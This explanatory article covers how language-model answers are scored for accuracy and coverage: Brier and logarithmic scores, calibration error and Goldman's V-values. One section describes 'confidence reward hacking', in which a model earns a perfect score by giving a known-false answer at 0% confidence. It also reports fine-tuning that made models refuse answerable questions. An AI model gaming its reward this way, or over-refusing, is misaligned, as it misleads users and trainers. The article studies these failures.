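# Scoring truthful answers from language models for both accuracy and coverage

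## What do accuracy and coverage mean when a language model answers questions?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers grade its answers to factual questions with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A reply can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it. One model answers yes, which is false and dangerous because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Another replies that it does not know, although it would have given the correct warning if the patient had pressed it. The second reply contains nothing untrue, but it leaves the patient without the warning.

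A grader who counts only false statements will prefer the second model, and will rate a model that never answers highest of all. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI systems, calls a system truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, but notes that a system that makes no statements passes trivially. It therefore wants developers to raise both the probability that whatever the system states is true and the probability that the system would state any given truth if asked about it. It compares the pair to soundness and completeness in logic, where a sound proof system proves only truths and a complete one proves all of them.

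Accuracy and coverage conflict because a model's uncertainty does not perfectly match its errors. Withholding every uncertain answer removes some correct ones too, while answering every question lets the errors through. Training can make a model too cautious or too willing to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, reports two studies in which fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) meant to teach refusal made models decline questions they should have answered. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a result by Kirichenko and colleagues that extra training in step-by-step reasoning worsened models' ability to abstain when they should by 24% on average, though that average is based on only two pairs of models.

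Accuracy is how close a model's claims or stated confidence levels are to the truth. Coverage is how much of the true information the questioner asked for appears in the model's answer. Many benchmarks instead use "accuracy" to mean the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. That figure combines accuracy and coverage as defined here, because an abstention lowers it as much as an error does.

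### Other things people call coverage

The word has at least three technical uses besides truth delivered, and they can come apart widely.

Research on selective prediction, which studies systems that may decline some inputs, uses "coverage" for the share of questions attempted. "Answer rate" is a clearer name. A model that attempts all 100 questions in a set and gets 60 right has an answer rate of 100%, but it gives only 60 of the 100 correct answers.

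For long answers, the relevant quantity is recall, the share of the facts a good answer should contain that the reply does contain. If a short biography should mention ten facts and a model's version mentions six, its recall is 60%. Recall is truth delivered, applied to a paragraph instead of a quiz, but unlike a quiz, it requires someone to decide which facts the answer should contain.

Conformal prediction uses "coverage" in a more distant sense. It is a family of statistical methods that return a set of candidate answers large enough to contain the right one with a probability fixed in advance, say 90%. Coverage is that probability. Asked for the year of a treaty, such a system might return 1847, 1848 and 1849, or every year of the nineteenth century. Either set counts as a success towards the 90% if it contains the right year, even though the whole century tells the questioner very little.

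### Belief, doubt and silence

Credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.95 that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is nearly sure of it and, if their credences are coherent, has a credence of 0.05 that he did not. Confidence is the probability that a model's answer is correct, either as the model states it, as in "David Fincher, 95%", or as researchers estimate it for the model. Confidence would equal credence in a model that had credences and reported them faithfully, but it isn't safe to assume that a model does either.

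A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which can only be judged across many answers. For example, if a model states 80% confidence in each of fifty answers and forty of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level.

A model abstains when it explicitly declines to answer because it doesn't know, as in "I don't know who directed it." It omits something when it leaves out a relevant truth, whether or not it says so. For example, if a patient asks which common painkillers to avoid while taking warfarin and the model names only ibuprofen, it has omitted aspirin. That answer is true, but unlike an abstention, it gives the patient no sign that anything is missing.

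A hedge is an answer given with reduced commitment. It can attach a number ("Fincher, 70%"), add a qualifying word ("probably Fincher"), offer several candidates ("Fincher or Soderbergh") or make a vaguer claim ("an American director"). Hedges are hard to score because they all give some information, and the line between hedging and abstaining is blurred. Wen and colleagues call it "partial abstention" when a model declines to answer and then guesses anyway. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses an automatic grader whose instructions list "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as signs of abstention. Under such instructions, "I am not sure, but I think it was Fincher" could be counted as an abstention even though it contains the correct answer. Two studies can therefore report different abstention rates for identical replies.

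### Ignorance and policy

Models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to what they know. Wen and colleagues define abstention broadly, as any refusal to answer, and trace it to three sources: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates each source with a pair of questions that differ in one detail. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title; adding "2006" makes it clear. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" has no answer because the book does not exist, but the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* does. For safety reasons, a model should refuse to give a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, but not one on planning weekly meals.

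Only the second pair depends on the model's knowledge. A model that refuses to write the lock-picking tutorial may still have the information to write it, so counting its refusal as "I don't know" would understate its knowledge and exaggerate how often it abstains because it lacks an answer. Ravikumar therefore separates policy refusals from "I don't know" answers and leaves the refusals to safety benchmarks.

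The three sources are less cleanly separated inside the model. For each source, Itai and colleagues computed the average difference in internal activity between questions that call for abstention and matching questions that can be answered. They then added that difference to the activity of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as it ran. Adding the pattern for one source also changed how often the model abstained for the others. The result is mainly about one small model, but it suggests that pushing a model towards more safety refusals could change how often it says it doesn't know, and a grader who doesn't distinguish the two would not notice.

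### Reading a model's confidence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three main ways to quantify how sure a model is of a proposition, such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*".

- Researchers can ask the model how confident it is and take the reply, "75%", at face value.
- They can ask "Who directed Fight Club?" a hundred times. If "David Fincher" comes back 95 times, they infer a confidence of about 95%; if it comes back 40 times, with Tarantino and Coppola sharing the rest, about 40%.
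- They can present the proposition, ask "True or False?", and read off the probability that the network assigns to the token "True" before it produces any text.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn the last method into a definition of credence for models. They take the question "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to it, call the sum as(*p*), and do the same for ways of dissenting, ds(*p*). The credence in *p* is then

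cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

If a model gives probability 0.60 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.15 to "no" and its equivalents, and the remaining 0.25 to evasions, its credence in "yes" is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8, because the calculation excludes evasions. A model that almost always evaded the question could still have a high credence on this definition, so evasion does not imply that the model has no view. The definition covers only revealed belief, and it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

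Methods of measuring a model's confidence often disagree. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the token probabilities of a model's answers explained only about 5% of the variation in the confidence it stated for them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that even a single method can give different numbers for the same answer. Across five open models and four sets of questions, they kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured token probabilities. The probabilities averaged 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which was better calibrated, stated confidence or token probability. A claim that a model "is 80% confident"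 is therefore incomplete without a description of how that confidence was measured.

### Do the numbers express beliefs?

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, partly because they disagree about what a belief is for. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a false belief is defective, whereas an internal state of a model trained only to predict text succeeds whenever it helps the prediction, true or not. They conclude that such models generally lack beliefs, but that models further trained for truthfulness may well have them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, distrust arguments based on a system's training objective. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth anyway because it helped. This analogy is evidence against the claim that a text predictor *cannot* track truth. It is a weaker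 objection to Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that such a model may represent the world correctly and deny only that truth is the standard for judging its representations.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model, and they set four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know, coherent across rephrasings and negations, and uniform across subjects, and it should help determine the model's output. These requirements are hard to meet in practice. Azaria and Mitchell had built classifiers that used a model's internal activity to separate true from false statements, with impressive accuracy on the statements they chose. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%,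 so the classifiers were probably not detecting belief.

There is better evidence that models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first requiring an answer and then allowing them to abstain. Confidence measured in the first round predicted which questions each model would abstain on in the second, with effects roughly ten times as large as those of other explanations, such as the question's topic. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also changed an internal confidence signal directly, and the model abstained less when they raised it and more when they lowered it. Some effect on abstention was likely, because they had derived the signal partly from the model's probability of abstaining. Stated confidence and token probability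 each captured only part of a richer internal representation of confidence.

Keeling and Street are not convinced that current methods measure credences, even if models have them. When a model states its confidence as a number, that number is randomly sampled and could have been different. Agreement between samples depends on settings that the user chooses, and a strict enough setting makes nearly any model look consistent. Token probabilities apply to words, not to the propositions that credences are about. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. That seems right, although later experiments by Kumaran and colleagues strengthen the case that something in these models functions partly as a credence.

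We can score a model's answers without deciding whether it has beliefs, though with some drawbacks. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, needs only the probability from the model. Alvin Goldman's V-values measure how strongly someone believes the true answers to the questions at issue, so applying them to a model requires choosing one of the readings above as a stand-in for belief. The usual argument for honest reporting is also weaker for models. Economists can motivate people to report what they really think by paying them according to their Brier scores, but Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a model cannot receive the payment and might not care about it.

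### Four models and ten questions

An invented example shows how the scores differ. Four models receive the same ten yes/no questions. Each question has one true answer, so nobody has to decide which facts a good reply should include.

| Model | Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | answers all ten with certainty | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Hedger | gives the same ten answers as Bold, each with confidence 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
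| Selective | answers five with certainty, stays silent on five | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Silent | answers none | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Bold and Hedger are identical in the last three columns, so a benchmark that records only right, wrong and withheld answers cannot distinguish them. Yet only Hedger is calibrated, since it gives its answers 0.8 confidence and gets eight out of ten correct. When Hedger answers "no" at 0.8, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, so on its two mistakes it still gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2, while Bold gives it zero.

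Selective gives no false answers but leaves five questions unanswered. Bold gives three more true answers than Selective, along with two false ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how much credit, if any, a model gets for not answering. The counts also don't show why Selective left those five questions unanswered. Its confidence might be 0.5 on each, meaning it has no idea which answer is right, or it might be 0.8, like Hedger's, and Selective still doesn't answer.

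## What does a Brier score reward, and what does it miss?

The Brier score separates Bold from Hedger because it uses the confidence that each model states. For each answer, take the stated confidence, subtract 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of those squares:

B = (1/*N*) Σ (*qᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of answers, *qᵢ* is the confidence stated for answer *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A model whose stated confidence is always 50% scores 0.25, however many of its answers are correct.

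Bold states a confidence of 1 every time. Its penalty is 0 for each of its eight right answers and 1 for each of its two wrong ones, so it scores 2/10, or 0.20. Hedger states a confidence of 0.8 every time. Its penalty is 0.04 for each right answer and 0.64 for each wrong one, so it scores (0.32 + 1.28)/10, or 0.16. Hedger does better only because Bold's stated confidence is higher than its 80% accuracy supports.

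The score began as a way to grade weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described how the grading systems of the time tempted forecasters into "playing the system", which meant working out which forecast would earn the best grade and issuing it in place of the one they believed. He tried his own score on ten forecasts of rain and got 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell wet spells from dry ones could have done no better than to say 30% every time, for a score of 0.42. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his figures are double today's and his scale runs from 0 to 2.)

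### Why honesty scores best

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *q*. With probability *p* the model pays (1 − *q*)², and with probability 1 − *p* it pays *q*². Its expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report. The squared term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest report scores better than any other. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls such a rule strictly proper. If another report can tie with the honest one for best, the rule is only proper.

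Under this formula, exaggeration worsens the expected score by the square of the gap between *q* and *p*. Bold reports 1 where 0.8 would be honest, so its expected score is 0.2², or 0.04, worse than Hedger's.

Squaring the penalty keeps a model from gaining by overstating its confidence. If the penalty were the plain distance between the model's confidence *q* and the outcome, a model with an 80% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.8 − 0.6*q*, which is lowest when *q* is 1. Goldman's V-value is linear in the same way.

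Once a model has answered, the answer is either right or wrong, so *p* has to stand for the model's own credence or for its success rate on similar questions. The guarantee also holds only on average, so overconfidence can win on a short test by luck. If each answer independently has an 80% chance of being right, Bold gets all ten right about 11% of the time, and then it beats Hedger with a score of 0 against 0.04.

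### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score is a sum of three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a shorter derivation. Sort the answers into groups that share the same stated confidence. Let *nₖ* be the number of answers in group *k*, *qₖ* their stated confidence, *aₖ* the share of them that are right, and *a* the share of all answers that are right. Then

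B = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*)(*qₖ* − *aₖ*)² − Σ (*nₖ*/*N*)(*aₖ* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

The first sum, calibration error, is how much the model's score would improve if it replaced each stated confidence with the actual success rate of its group. The second sum, resolution, measures how far those success rates spread around the average, and it lowers the score. A model with high resolution gives different confidence to answers that differ in reliability. The last term, uncertainty, is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall success rate.

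Neither Bold nor Hedger has any resolution, because each assigns a single probability to all its answers. A fifth model, Sorter, gives the same ten answers. It assigns a probability of 1 to five of them, all right, and 0.6 to the other five, three of which are right.

| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Hedger | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
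| Sorter | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Hedger and Sorter are both perfectly calibrated, but Sorter is more useful because it shows the user which five answers need checking. Brier's paper includes a set of 85 forecasts in which rain followed only half of those that put its chance at 80% or more, so the forecasters needed to adjust their scale. But he added that even a good match between forecast and frequency would not show how useful the forecasts were, because the most useful ones are close to 0 or 1.

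*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this split from squared error to proper scores in general. All proper scores reward calibration and resolution, but they differ in how heavily they penalize particular mistakes.

### One confident error

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. Hedger's logarithmic score is 0.50. Bold's is infinite because Bold gave zero probability to the truth on two questions, and it would stay infinite however many other questions Bold answered correctly.

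The Brier and logarithmic scores differ sharply in how they penalize wrong answers given with near certainty. A wrong answer given at 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 99.9%, the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9. The Brier score hardly distinguishes the two errors, although 99% confidence implies one wrong answer in a hundred and 99.9% implies one in a thousand.

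Which treatment is right depends on what people do with the answers. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) makes this connection exact, building on a theorem by Mark Schervish. Suppose a reader acts on an answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*. Acting on a wrong answer brings a loss of *t*, and ignoring a right one brings a loss of 1 − *t*, which makes *t* the sensible threshold. Suppose also that the reader's threshold is unknown and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The reader acts on a wrong answer stated at confidence *q* whenever the threshold is below *q*, so the average loss is the integral of *t* from 0 to *q*, or *q*²/2. The reader ignores a right answer whenever the threshold is above *q*, so the same calculation gives an average loss of (1 − *q*)²/2, and both averages are half the corresponding Brier penalties.

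The logarithmic score comes from the same calculation with each threshold weighted by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). This puts most of the weight near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. For example, someone deciding whether to combine ibuprofen with warfarin should act on a "yes" only at very high confidence, and the logarithmic score seems the better guide for such questions. The Brier score's even weighting is easier to defend for a mixed set of trivia questions, and a single mistake cannot ruin the score for the whole test.

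### Accuracy as the aim of belief

Philosophers also use the Brier score to explain why credences ought to obey the laws of probability. They start from veritism, Goldman's name for the view that beliefs are better the more accurate they are. On the strict version, only accuracy makes a credence good as a credence. A measure of inaccuracy then measures how badly a believer is doing, and philosophers can apply principles for choosing between actions to credences as well.

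James Joyce made the argument in 1998 from a principle that is hard to reject, that you shouldn't choose an option if another is better whatever happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. If it rains, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52, and the total is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have given 0.50 either way, so this person can know they are less accurate than they could have been without knowing whether it will rain. Joyce proved that for every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them is more accurate whatever happens. With a suitable measure of accuracy, no alternative is more accurate in every case than a set that obeys those laws.

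The argument depends on which measures of inaccuracy count as "suitable". Levinstein describes an urn with a red, a green and a blue ball, one of which someone will draw at random. A sensible person has a credence of 1/3 in each colour. If inaccuracy is plain distance from the truth, that person's total is 4/3 whichever ball is drawn, while someone with a credence of zero in all three colours gets a total of 1. Plain distance therefore ranks a person who is sure that no ball will be drawn as more accurate. Squared distance reverses the ranking, with totals of 2/3 for the sensible person and 1 for the other. But the veritist must justify choosing squared distance without already assuming the laws of probability.

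The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes several attempts to justify a measure of inaccuracy, most of which have a clear gap. Joyce required that averaging two equally inaccurate sets of credences should always reduce inaccuracy. Patrick Maher replied that Joyce's reasons show only that averaging should not increase inaccuracy, and this weaker condition isn't enough for the proof. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew derived the Brier score as the only legitimate measure, but they assumed that inaccuracy depends on Euclidean distance, which is itself calculated from squared differences.

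Williams and Pettigrew make a more promising attempt, which builds on Frank Ramsey's remark about toadstools. If someone must have the same credence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best credence is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Together with two technical conditions, this principle picks out the strictly proper measures. *How should we measure accuracy in epistemology?* derives a similar class from the decomposition, by requiring that closeness to the truth always equal calibration plus refinement (how cleanly a believer's credences separate truths from falsehoods). Both arguments start from the idea that matching frequencies is good, which is plausible, though a committed defender of plain distance could reject it.

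Levinstein responds by giving up on a purely epistemic justification. If credences matter because people act on them, the threshold argument already explains why a rational person would use a strictly proper rule. This seems a better justification for grading language models, since people do act on their answers. But it doesn't favour the Brier score over every other proper rule, since the choice depends on which decisions people face.

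Some philosophers also deny that accuracy is all that matters. If a coin lands heads, someone who was certain it would, for no reason, gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while someone who said 50% gets 0.25. These philosophers consider the 50% credence better because it fits the evidence. Veritists, who hold that only accuracy matters, reply that the rules for respecting evidence can be derived from the pursuit of accuracy. Christopher Meacham doubts that these derivations fit together, because they rely on different principles of choice that may be incompatible.

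Incoherent credences don't necessarily make a language model irrational. Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others, and a model isn't irrational for violating norms that don't apply to it. We can still use the Brier score to grade such a model's answers.

### A perfect score for a wrong answer

A language model that states confidence in its own answer affects the event on which it will be scored, because it picks the answer, whereas a weather forecaster has no control over whether it rains. Strict propriety does not prevent the model from improving its score through its choice of answer.

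A model that honestly reports its confidence *p* has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.16 at 0.2 or 0.8, 0.09 at 0.9, and zero at 0 or 1. A model asked for the capital of Australia can therefore reply "Vienna, 0%" and get a perfect score, because it correctly gave its answer no chance of being right.

A model can get a better Brier score by giving an answer it knows is false than by giving its best guess. If its best guess has a 60% chance of being right, giving that guess with honest confidence incurs an average penalty of 0.24, while giving a known falsehood with 0% confidence incurs none. A model that did this on every question would score better than Bold, Hedger and Sorter without giving any correct answers. Propriety guarantees only that honest confidence is best for whichever answer the model gives, not that the model has a reason to give a good answer.

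The trick of giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence is harmless on yes/no questions, because "yes, 0%" gives the user as much information as "no, 100%". On open questions the user learns little, since ruling out Vienna leaves every other city. The three-part split of the Brier score shows how the trick still earns a good score. In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term, *a*(1 − *a*), depends on the climate. When a model is scored on its own answers, *a* is its success rate, so the term is as small for a model that is right 5% of the time as for one that is right 95% of the time.

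Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) raise this worry about using such scores as training rewards in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call the behaviour "confidence reward hacking" and list the Brier and logarithmic scores, each used alone, among the rules that encourage it. Damani and colleagues address it by giving one point for a correct answer and then subtracting the Brier loss. An honest model can then expect *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which always rises with the chance of being right. This fails with the logarithmic score because its penalties are too large. A model that honestly reports 50% confidence can expect about −0.19, less than the zero it would get for an answer it knows is false.

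A milder version of the problem occurs at the other end of the curve, where *p* is 1. "A city in the southern hemisphere, 100%" also scores perfectly if the grader accepts it as correct. The Brier score measures whether confidence matches correctness, so the grader must decide how much information an answer needs.

### Easy questions and missing ones

Selective's average over the five questions it answered is 0, which looks better than Hedger's 0.16 only because the average leaves out the other five questions. The Brier formula does not define a penalty for leaving a question unanswered.

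Gneiting and Raftery warn that competing forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if they refer to the same set of cases. Otherwise, the scores mix the difficulty of the cases with the skill of the forecaster. For example, a model that gives every answer 100% confidence and is right on 97% of an easy quiz scores 0.03. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right on 60% of a hard quiz scores 0.24. The overconfident model looks eight times better, even though both scores could come from the same model if its confidence was corrected before the hard quiz.

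Meteorologists try to correct for difficulty with a skill score, which measures improvement over a simple reference forecast. If the reference is the average frequency of rain, Brier's ten forecasts score 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no improvement. Gneiting and Raftery note that these scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. However, Murphy found that for the Brier version, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many forecasts.

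If the reference forecast is the model's own success rate, Hedger gets a skill of 0, and so does a model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence. Skill therefore doesn't reflect the difference in how many questions each can answer. Using the same reference forecast for every model avoids this, but someone has to choose that forecast.

### Expected calibration error

Many papers on language models report expected calibration error (ECE) alongside the Brier score or in place of it. The calculation sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

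ECE = Σ (*nₘ*/*N*) |*aₘ* − *cₘ*|

where bin *m* holds *nₘ* answers with average confidence *cₘ*, and a share *aₘ* of them are right. Bold's ECE is 0.20. Hedger and Sorter both get 0.

ECE therefore has no counterpart to resolution, and a model can get an ECE of zero by stating its average success rate every time, as Hedger does. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a constant report is perfectly calibrated. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ECE can be zero even when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The same constant report would get a Brier score equal to the full uncertainty term.

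An example of Joyce's shows how badly calibration and the Brier score can disagree. There are four propositions, and only the first two are true. One person has a credence of 0.5 in all four, and another has credences of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0. The first person is perfectly calibrated, since half of the propositions are true. The second is not, because the proposition with a credence of 0.1 is false. The first person's Brier score is 0.25 and the second's is 0.0025, yet it is hard to see why anyone would prefer the first person's opinions.

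ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, a model that is certain of its one wrong answer and gives 0% to its one right answer has an average confidence and a success rate of 50%, so its ECE is zero while its Brier score is the worst possible. Narrower bins keep such errors from canceling but hold fewer answers, which makes the measured success rates noisy. Like the Brier score, ECE also makes models look better on easy test sets. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can look well calibrated when nearly all the answers are right.

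The two measures are more informative together, as results from Damani and colleagues show. They tested models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. A model trained only to be correct was right 63.0% of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model that claimed certainty every time would get the same figures, so this one was in effect a real-life Bold. A version whose training also used the Brier score was right 62.1% of the time. Its ECE fell to 0.03, which looks close to perfect, and its Brier score fell to 0.21. Stating 62.1% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.235. Most of the improvement therefore came from reducing unwarranted certainty, and only 0.02 to 0.03 of it came from telling right answers apart from wrong ones.

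## What does a V-value reward, and why does it favour overconfidence?

The Brier score measures how well a model's confidence matches its correctness, whereas Alvin Goldman wanted to measure how much of the truth people end up believing. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), he proposed judging social practices, such as asking a friend or trusting testimony, by whether they bring people closer to the truth. He called this kind of worth veritistic value, or V-value.

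The simplest version has three levels. On a yes/no question, someone who believes the true answer gets 1, someone who withholds judgment gets 0.5, and someone who rejects the true answer gets 0. The graded version uses credence instead:

V = credence in the true answer.

*A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson, 2011) gives the example of Mary, who has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow. If it rains, her V-value is 0.8. If it stays dry, her V-value is 0.2, provided that her credences in "rain" and "no rain" add up to 1.

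Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, starts from the common view that people have two intellectual goals, to believe truths and to avoid errors. On a yes/no question, a single number, the V-value, can cover both, because any credence in the false answer leaves less for the true one. The V-value does not depend on Mary's reasons, so it is the same whether she got her 0.8 from a horoscope or a forecast. Goldman thinks justification matters too, but he treats it as a separate kind of value.

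### Which questions count, and whose beliefs

In Goldman's theory, a belief has V-value only if it answers a question that interests the person who holds it. Otherwise people could raise their scores by learning trivial facts, such as the number of threads in their carpets. Some critics objected that this makes the theory depend on interests that have nothing to do with knowledge. Fallis (2005), in *Epistemic Value Theory and Social Epistemology*, replies that any theory meant to guide real decisions has to include such interests. He argues that Goldman's theory should go further and make the value of a true belief depend on *how* interested we are in the topic.

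Such weights can change which model looks better. Suppose one model correctly warns a patient against taking ibuprofen with warfarin but answers only six of nine trivia questions correctly, while another answers all nine correctly but gets the warning wrong. Both answer with certainty. Their unweighted average V-values are 0.7 and 0.9. If the warfarin question counts as much as the nine trivia questions together, the averages become 0.83 and 0.5. The weighted ranking seems right for a patient, though someone has to set the weights and defend them.

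Goldman also averages over people, since many practices are meant to inform a whole community. In his example, which Olsson repeats, four people start with credences of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 in a true proposition, an average of 0.55. After some practice, such as a discussion, their credences are 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80, an average of 0.75. The practice gets credit for a gain of 0.20, although the third person is now further from the truth. A full evaluation then averages over many applications of the practice, with groups of different sizes and different starting beliefs.

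No published evaluation of language models appears to use V-values by name, so applying them to models is an analogy. A grader could treat the model as the believer and average its credences in the true answers over a set of questions. Or a grader could measure users' credences before and after they read the model's answers, which is closer to what Goldman had in mind. For example, if a patient has a credence of 0.5 that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and fully trusts the model, a correct warning raises their credence in the truth by 0.5 and a false reassurance lowers it by 0.5. The calculations below use the first method because it needs only the model's answers.

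Both forms leave open how to score silence. Someone who withholds judgment has considered a question without settling it, whereas someone who has never thought about it has no opinion to score. The values 1, 0.5 and 0 cover believing, withholding and rejecting, but neither Olsson's summary nor Goldman's 2009 account gives a value for having no opinion. Selective, the model that answers five of ten questions correctly and says nothing about the rest, scores 0.75 if silence counts as withholding, 0.50 if it counts as no credence in the truth, and 1 if unanswered questions are excluded. Bold scores 0.80 on the same questions, so Selective ranks above it only if unanswered questions are excluded.

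The value of 0.5 also suits only yes/no questions. Someone who divides their credence equally among ten possible directors of *Fight Club* has a credence of 0.1 in the right one.

### The pull towards certainty

Suppose a model's answer to a yes/no question has probability *p* of being right, and the model reports a confidence of *r*. If the answer is right, the V-value is *r*; if it is wrong, the V-value is 1 − *r*. The expected V-value is

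*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*r*.

For a given *p*, the average score is a straight line in *r*. When *p* is above 0.5, the line slopes upwards, so the best report is 1. At *p* = 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 earns 0.58 on average and a report of 1 earns 0.70. The graded V-value is therefore not a proper scoring rule, unlike the Brier score, whose squared penalty makes the honest report best.

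Exaggerating confidence from *p* to 1 gains (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) on average. The gain is zero when *p* is 0.5 or 1, 0.12 when *p* is 0.7 or 0.8, and highest, at 0.125, when *p* is 0.75. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore strongest for answers that are probably right but still need checking. Weighting questions by interest would not remove this incentive, because the slope on each question would still be positive.

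The models from the earlier example show the effect. Bold has a credence of 1 in the truth on eight questions and 0 on two, for an average of 0.80. Hedger has a credence of 0.8 in the truth on eight questions and 0.2 on two, for an average of 0.68. Sorter gives the same ten answers but is certain of five, all of them correct, and 60% confident in the other five.

| Model | V-value (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
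|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sorter | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Hedger | 0.68 | 0.16 |

Bold moves from last place to first. To see why, suppose Hedger raised its confidence from 0.8 to 1 on every answer. Its V-value would rise by 0.2 on each of the eight right answers and fall by 0.2 on each of the two wrong ones. Its Brier penalty would shrink by only 0.04 on each right answer and grow by 0.36 on each wrong one. V-values rise and fall in proportion to the confidence placed in the truth, with no extra penalty for a large error, so a model that is right more often than wrong scores higher by sounding certain.

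Hedger's score of 0.68 also understates how useful its answers are to a reader. A reader who accepted each answer at random with probability 0.8, and otherwise believed the opposite, would be right 68% of the time. A sensible reader who had to choose would accept every answer, because each is more likely right than wrong, and would be right 80% of the time. Bold's reader is right equally often, but Hedger's reader also knows that about two answers in ten are wrong.

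### Where V-values do better than the Brier score

Answering "Vienna, 0%" when asked for the capital of Australia does not by itself raise a model's V-value, which depends on its credence in Canberra. V-values also distinguish a model that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence from one that is right 5% of the time and reports 5% confidence, which the Brier score cannot do. The first has an average V-value of at least 0.90, while the second has one close to 0 if it spreads its remaining credence over many wrong answers. The V-value is therefore more informative here about how much truth a model holds.

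But a single stated confidence is often not enough to calculate the V-value. If a model replies "Sydney, 70%", its credence in Canberra could be anything from 0% to 30%. The grader has to ask the model for its other credences or estimate them, for example by sampling many answers.

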